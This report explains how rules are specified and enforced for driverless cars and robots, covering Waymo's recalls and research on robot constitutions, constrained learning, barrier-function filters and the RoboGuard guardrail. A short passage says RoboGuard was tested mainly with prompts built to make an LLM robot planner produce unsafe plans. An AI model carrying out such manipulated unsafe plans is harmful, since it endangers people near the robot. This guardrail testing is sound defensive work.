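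California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways on 11 November. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment, and noted that corrective action after the May incidents had not prevented the new ones. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban remains until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

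Waymo filed its two further recalls on 19 November and announced them the next day. It was still working on a remedy for closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Hawkins told KJZZ that the cars already had a software update for the freeway problems, but the update Waymo had finished was for officers' hand signals.

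AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the freeway filing. It lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. These 11 incidents in 40 days show that the June remedy did not solve the problem. There were 13 in 38 days before the remedy, but the two counts are only roughly comparable because Waymo had added freeway service in Miami and Austin, nobody has published the freeway mileage, and the two filings may count incidents differently.

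The current fix is to narrow the operational design domain. This takes effect immediately and is easy to check, since a car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. But it also moves trips onto streets with more junctions and pedestrians, so its effect on overall safety is unclear.

The ban makes it harder to test a permanent repair, because Waymo may use California's freeways only with a specialist behind the wheel. Suppose 1,000 driverless cars had been using freeways when the 11 incidents occurred. Fifty supervised cars, each driving as far per day, would then have one such incident about every 73 days. They would need around 220 days without one to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen at all. Waymo can shorten this by sending test cars to roadworks or by using simulation, but then its engineers choose the situations, and they are more likely to overlook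 an improvised police manoeuvre than a planned closure.

### School buses: yielding at the wrong moment

The school-bus recall is the clearest example of a failed priority order. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), when a car was stopping or had stopped for a school bus, its software could classify it as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

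The preference for keeping out of the way had existed for some time, but the fault appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025. That release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and they began to classify themselves as blocking someone. A bad priority order can therefore remain harmless until another component creates a situation where it matters. Engineers who change a prediction model would need to test the priority order again, even if they haven't changed the order itself.

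Waymo's repair was to stop ranking the duty to make way above the duty to remain stationary for a school bus. An exception would have had a similar effect:

G (in the way of a priority vehicle ∧ no school bus signalling stop ⇒ make way)

Waymo installed the change between 5 and 17 November 2025. It reported no collisions and 12 citations connected with the fault.

BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had listed 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, including one with a pupil still in the road. The district counted at least five after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under review came after Waymo said it had installed the update.

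The recall covered cars that stopped, or began to stop, and then moved off. Correcting the priority order would not keep a car from passing the bus if it never detected the bus's signals. Some of the later violations may have happened for this reason.

### Flooded roads: a response that was too weak

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The failure was in the admissible range, which allowed the car to keep moving at a lower speed when only stopping was safe.

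A rule for flooded roads has to require the car to stop while it is still uncertain how deep the water is. Slowing down is a reasonable response to many uncertain obstacles because it gives the car more time to identify them, but a car can hardly measure the depth of water from the surface, and the first clear sign of danger may be a loss of control.

The same day, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars were approved to drive, using weather-based restrictions and map changes. This was an interim remedy, and NHTSA demanded an amended report describing the final one. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. If some of those entries happened after 20 April, the interim restrictions were not strict enough.

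Closing areas based on the forecast also protects cars only from predicted floods. A burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, so the car still needs its own rule for stopping.

### The power outage: too many requests for help

During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm this. The outage caused so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer and added to the congestion.

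The recovery obligation to stop and request human help works for one car, but it can fail when hundreds have the same problem at once. If 300 cars each send a request every five minutes and each answer takes 30 seconds, the 60 requests a minute would keep 30 people fully occupied. With only 20 people on duty, the queue would grow by 20 requests every minute.

Cruise's car acted without waiting for remote staff, while Waymo's cars waited when many of them could have proceeded with care. A single rule about asking for help cannot suit both situations. After contact with a person, a car should wait for an answer, however long it takes. At a dark traffic light, it needs a rule it can follow on its own if no answer comes. Waymo said it would fix this by giving its cars information about power outages so that they could cross such junctions more decisively.

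### Commands from police and emergency services

The second recall of 19 November concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies reports that a Waymo car stopped at an officer's signal on 8 May 2026. Passing traffic then hid the officer from view, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a collision. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* probably describes the same incident. In that report, a Waymo car collided with a passenger car at 8 mph in May 2026 at a junction in Austin where police were directing traffic. Nobody reported an injury.

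The clause that failed was an invariant with a memory. An officer's signal to stop remains in force when a lorry blocks the view, so the rule should be

G (officer signals stop ⇒ standstill W officer signals go)

The car apparently treated the officer's command as valid only while it could detect the officer. Cruise's software made a similar error when it lost track of the pedestrian. In both cases, the car responded only to what its sensors currently detected, although the danger continued outside their range.

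The stricter rule also has a weakness, because the officer may leave without giving another signal. The car then needs remote help or a way to recognise that normal traffic has resumed. Waymo distributed its update between mid-September and 6 November, so some cars drove without it for about six months after the crash.

California's DMV approved new rules on 28 April 2026, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). The rules let emergency officials send a manufacturer an electronic request to keep its vehicles out of an area. Vehicles have two minutes to leave or avoid the area, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News reports that cars already inside must leave, no others may enter, and a violation can lead to restriction or suspension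 of the manufacturer's permit. The rules also set new standards for remote staff.

Such an order changes the operational design domain from outside. It could keep robotaxis away from a fire or a burst water main before their sensors detect anything. It is less suitable for a traffic break, because the break moves along the road and may end before anyone has drawn a zone on a map.

The duty to leave also needs a place in the priority order. If a robotaxi in the zone has just hit someone, driving away within two minutes could repeat the Cruise crash, so the duty to remain stationary has to rank higher. A car surrounded by fire hoses or people on foot may have no safe way out. Hogan raises a related conflict: police direct a robotaxi onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the officer's command overrides the limits of the car's domain.

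### What the crash statistics show

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, according to Potter. About a year earlier, BGR gave the company's figures as 91% and 80%. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles were falling. This supports the claim of improvement but not the comparison with human drivers, which depends on choosing human crash data from similar roads.

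The statistics count collisions, so they exclude most of the cases described here. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed-lane incidents of October and November. When a car drives past workers at freeway speed without hitting anyone, those miles count as collision-free.

Averages can also hide a problem on a small part of the network. If roadworks made up 0.1% of the miles and the cars crashed there ten times as often as elsewhere, the overall crash rate would rise by less than 1%. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison over moderate distances. According to the California State Assembly's paper, Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles in the state since 2023. The US average is slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, which would mean fewer than one expected death over that distance.

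If Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, the ban may increase the risk to some passengers who now take a conventional taxi on the freeway. But the DMV acted to protect construction workers, and the figures, which average over all trips, do not measure the risk to them.

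## Constraints for robots driven by learned models

Waymo tried to fix its school-bus fault by changing the priority of one duty. A robot controlled by a *vision-language-action model* may have no priority order to change. This kind of model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", into motion. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. If nobody in the recordings carried water over a laptop, the robot may also avoid doing so, but the imitation objective doesn't require it to.

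The rule "do not carry water over electronics" has no ready formula. A sensor can measure the distance to a person, but this rule needs a program that recognises laptops and can tell a full cup from an empty one. Developers can give the rule to a model in ordinary language, train the robot to make violations rare, or translate the rule into a formula that a separate filter enforces.

### Rules in ordinary language

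The best-known rules for robots come from fiction. In the 1942 story "Runaround", Isaac Asimov ranked three laws. A robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey humans unless this conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. In the story, a robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous pool on Mercury but runs in circles around it. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would fetch the fuel, because obedience outranks self-preservation. It circles because the two laws act like terms in a weighted sum that balance near the pool. A human breaks the deadlock by walking into danger, which triggers the first law.

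Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that roboticists in 2009 said they could not program such laws because they are in English. Language models can now apply English rules, though imperfectly. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, call a list of these rules a *robot constitution* and place it at the start of the model's prompt. They generated most of their rules automatically:

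1. An image model adds a hazard, such as a chainsaw, to an ordinary photograph of a home or office.
2. A language model invents good and bad instructions for the new scene, and a rule against the bad ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.
3. A program merges the rules, adding one only if the list doesn't already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict.
4. A language model looks for a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule and repeats the search.

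Asimov's first law could forbid life-saving surgery because a surgeon has to injure the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

A model then judges whether each instruction violates the constitution. The ASIMOV benchmark compares such judgments with those of people. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time without a constitution and 87.7% with the constitution that scored best overall. This gain is modest and probably overstated, because the researchers compared 339 constitutions on the same test.

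In live trials with a camera, the checker refused to let someone cut a banana because one rule protected fragile items. This was a plain error in matching the word "fragile" to an object. The checker also refused to let someone cut an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard the egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

Rules can also conflict. One generated constitution has a rule not to hesitate to activate emergency systems if a situation becomes unsafe, and another not to make assumptions without sufficient evidence. If the robot detects a faint haze in a corridor, the first rule is a reason to raise the alarm and the second is a reason to wait. A rulebook could rank the two rules, but this constitution does not, so the model has to choose. Sermanet and colleagues leave resolving such conflicts to future work and do not intend their constitutions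 for uses that require safety guarantees.

### Whether models can apply a robot's limits

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise when a rule applies. In one part of its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, the model receives an image and a limit for a particular robot, such as a payload of 10 kg per arm. It must point to the objects the robot may handle, and pointing to even one forbidden object counts as a violation. Across 164 cases, the tested models' violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%.

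The largest models did much better with written descriptions of accidents than with video, identifying the most likely injury from the descriptions 92.3% of the time on average. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used video to estimate the last moment at which a robot could prevent an injury, its estimates were off by 0.75 s on average. At 1.5 m/s, the hospital robot covers more than a metre in that time.

Training on only 200 more examples gave one of Google DeepMind's robot models the lowest violation rate of any tested. The model learned to list the objects in the image and mark each as permitted or forbidden before answering. However, the training examples were generated the same way as the test, so the gain may be smaller in a real kitchen.

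These figures date from September 2025, and newer models may do better. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released a new generation of robot models and another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. The benchmark tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The company reports that its new reasoning model can bring the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close.

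The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), claims significant gains in following safety instructions but gives no figures and refers readers to the release post. It also tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare, which would probably rule out the hospital robot. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, says that ASIMOV-Agentic tests the model's behaviour but does not certify the whole system or determine what a robot may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind's report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) says the company combines such reasoning with lower-level systems for tasks such as collision avoidance.

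### Limits built into training

Developers can also penalise unsafe behaviour during training. Later methods often compare themselves with SafeVLA, by Borong Zhang and colleagues, whose dataset is public as SafeVLAEval's *safety-chores*. Such *constrained learning* gives the robot a reward r for progress and a cost c for unsafe events, such as collisions. It then looks for the policy that solves

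maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ]
subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over many trips, t counts time steps, γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and d is the cost limit. In practice, the training program maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. It raises λ when the average cost is above d and lowers it when the average is below d, so nobody has to set λ by hand.

The limit applies to an average, so individual trips can still exceed it. Suppose each collision counts as 1, the limit d is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. A robot that collides once in every ten trips meets the limit, and so does one that has ten collisions in one trip out of a hundred. Setting d to one in a million would make collisions rare, but testers would need about three million trips without a collision to confirm at 95% confidence that the robot meets the limit.

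Taniguchi, in *[memo]SafeVLA*, notes a claimed safety improvement of 83.58% over the previous best method. This relative figure doesn't show how many violations remain. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that limits on average cost often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Its method trains a second network to estimate the Hamilton-Jacobi reachability value function from camera images. The robot pursues its task where this network predicts it can stay safe, and concentrates on recovery near unsafe states. Another model scores the images for danger, so people don't have to label every step.

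Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA reduced the total safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. This is encouraging because cautious robots often complete fewer tasks. But a network now estimates the safe region, and errors in the danger scores can carry over into that estimate.

Robots that learn by trial and error also make mistakes, which are expensive and dangerous on a real robot. *SafeDojo* (2026) therefore trains the robot inside a video world model, a network that predicts what the camera would record after an action. The method estimates progress and collision risk from these predictions. Mistakes inside the world model cause no physical damage, but the robot cannot learn about hazards that the model fails to predict.

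*VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning alone has no explicit mechanism for enforcing a limit while the robot is running, and recommends a separate constraint layer that needs no training.

### Translating words into geometry

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built such a layer for a robot arm. It turns the rule about water and electronics into a control barrier function:

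1. The system builds a three-dimensional map from 50 to 200 images and labels each object.
2. It asks a language model about one pair at a time, for example whether a cup of water may be above a laptop. It repeats each question and takes the majority answer.
3. If the answer is no, it fits a smooth shape around the laptop and extends it upwards beyond the robot's reach.
4. A safety filter keeps the robot's hand outside the shape.

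In simplified form, the barrier function for a laptop might be

h = (x/0.2)² + (y/0.15)² − 1

where x and y are the hand's horizontal distances from the laptop's centre in metres. Height doesn't appear, so lifting the cup higher doesn't help. At x = 0.3 and y = 0, h is 1.25. The filter lets h fall at a rate of at most h², which allows the hand to approach at about 10 cm/s. If the language model advises caution, the limit becomes h²/4 and the permitted speed drops to 2.6 cm/s. A dry sponge gets no such constraint and may pass over the laptop.

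Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a remotely controlled physical arm, with 40 movements for each method. The table gives the share of time steps in which the arm violated a constraint.

| Objects on the table | Object in the hand | No filter | Collision filter only | Filter with translated rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
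| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |

The filter also ran with learned policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave.

The zeros show that the filter enforced the constraints it received, but they don't show that those constraints were correct. On a separate set of more than 50 correct constraints, the language model found 78% when asked for all of them at once, and only 29% of its answers were correct. When asked about one pair at a time, it found 99%, and 60% of its answers were correct. At those rates, asking about pairs would find almost all of 50 correct constraints and add about 33 unnecessary ones. Unnecessary constraints are usually safer than missing ones, but they can prevent the arm from finishing its task.

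A wrong label can remove a constraint. If the map labels the laptop as a tray, the filter may let the arm carry water over it. The experiments used static scenes, so they don't show what happens when someone puts a phone on the table after the robot has built its map. To avoid infeasibility, Brunke and colleagues made the rule to keep the cup upright a penalty rather than a hard constraint, so the arm could still tip water onto the table beside the laptop.

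### Translating words into temporal logic

For a mobile robot, the filter can check a whole plan instead of individual movements. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present RoboGuard, which starts from three general rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. A language model separate from the planner reads the robot's map and translates these rules into temporal logic. If region 1 is a construction area, for example, it might write

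G ¬goto(region 1)

A conventional program then checks the planner's list of actions against all the formulas. If the plan violates any of them, the safety specification overrides it. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan satisfies the formulas whatever the planner proposes.

The RoboGuard evaluation mainly used prompts designed to make the planner misbehave. In simulation, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all the harmless tasks. On a physical wheeled robot, none of 35 unsafe requests succeeded. If those requests were typical, the true failure rate would be below about 8% at 95% confidence.

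The remaining failures came from the translation into formulas. In some cases, the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the model wrote formulas without first reasoning step by step, the share of unsafe plans carried out in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. An inaccurate map also causes failures, since the system can't write a constraint about a person who is missing from the map.

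A translated formula can also miss the purpose of a rule. For rules against blocking a place, the instructions to the language model suggest the pattern

G (goto(exit) ⇒ F ¬goto(exit))

This formula refers to the robot's actions, not its position. A robot could satisfy its literal terms by driving to the exit and answering a question there, while still blocking the doorway. The hospital robot in the fire door would need a formula that refers to its position and sets a deadline for leaving. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that the type of temporal logic they use may be unsuitable when the robot's dynamics are critical to safety, so the robot still needs a lower-level filter for speed and distance.

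### Tests on physical robots in 2026

Developers now also connect general-purpose models to robot arms. *LEASH* (2026) compares models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon with and without its safeguard, in 3,312 simulated runs and 143 on a physical arm. Each physical configuration attempted 13 tasks once, so even a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 20%. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Luna from the physical tests because it had moved the arm unpredictably in preliminary trials. This was sensible, but the physical results therefore omit a model for which a safeguard may matter most.

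Another weakness of simulated tests is that resetting the scene after each attempt does not demonstrate physical recovery, as the survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) points out. If a simulated robot spills water on a laptop, the laptop is dry again for the next attempt. A real robot would need a recovery obligation, such as putting the cup down, keeping away from the wet cables and calling someone.

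### Few general rules or many specific ones

Sermanet and colleagues argue that short, general rules depend too much on the model's own judgment, though they cite earlier work in which a principle close to "do what's best for humanity" guided a language model effectively. A short list is also practical because people can read it and a model can process it quickly. To test their argument, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad while still obeying its constitution. The table shows the model's agreement with people in both conditions.

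| Constitution | Characters | Normal judgment | Reversed judgment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Two lines titled "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
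| 128 rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The two-line constitution did as well as the longest one when the model's judgment was normal, but much worse when that judgment was reversed, because the meaning of "good person" depends on the model. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" leaves less to interpret. This matters for a robot's small onboard model because its judgment may be poor even without tampering.

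But the table is weaker evidence for specific rules than it seems, because longer rules are not necessarily more specific. The researchers observe that repeated amendment makes rules both longer and more general. Amending Asimov's laws ten times tripled their length and lowered both scores. On questions based on hospital injury reports, six generated rules raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement with people from 89.7% to 94.7%, while twelve rules amended ten times raised it only to 92.3%. The longest constitution is about the length of a short novel, so few people would check it for conflicts.

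RoboGuard is a compromise in which people write a few general rules and a model derives specific ones for each map. When the researchers replaced the original rules with two for disaster response, the share of unsafe plans carried out fell from 97.5% to 2.5%, with no loss on harmless tasks. This seems the better approach where people can inspect the derived rules before the robot acts on them. Someone at each site still has to decide how the general rules apply, because a rule such as "Do not harm anyone" is compatible with different behaviors. Sermanet and colleagues note that a factory might want its robots to freeze when people are near, while a hospital may need them to keep working.
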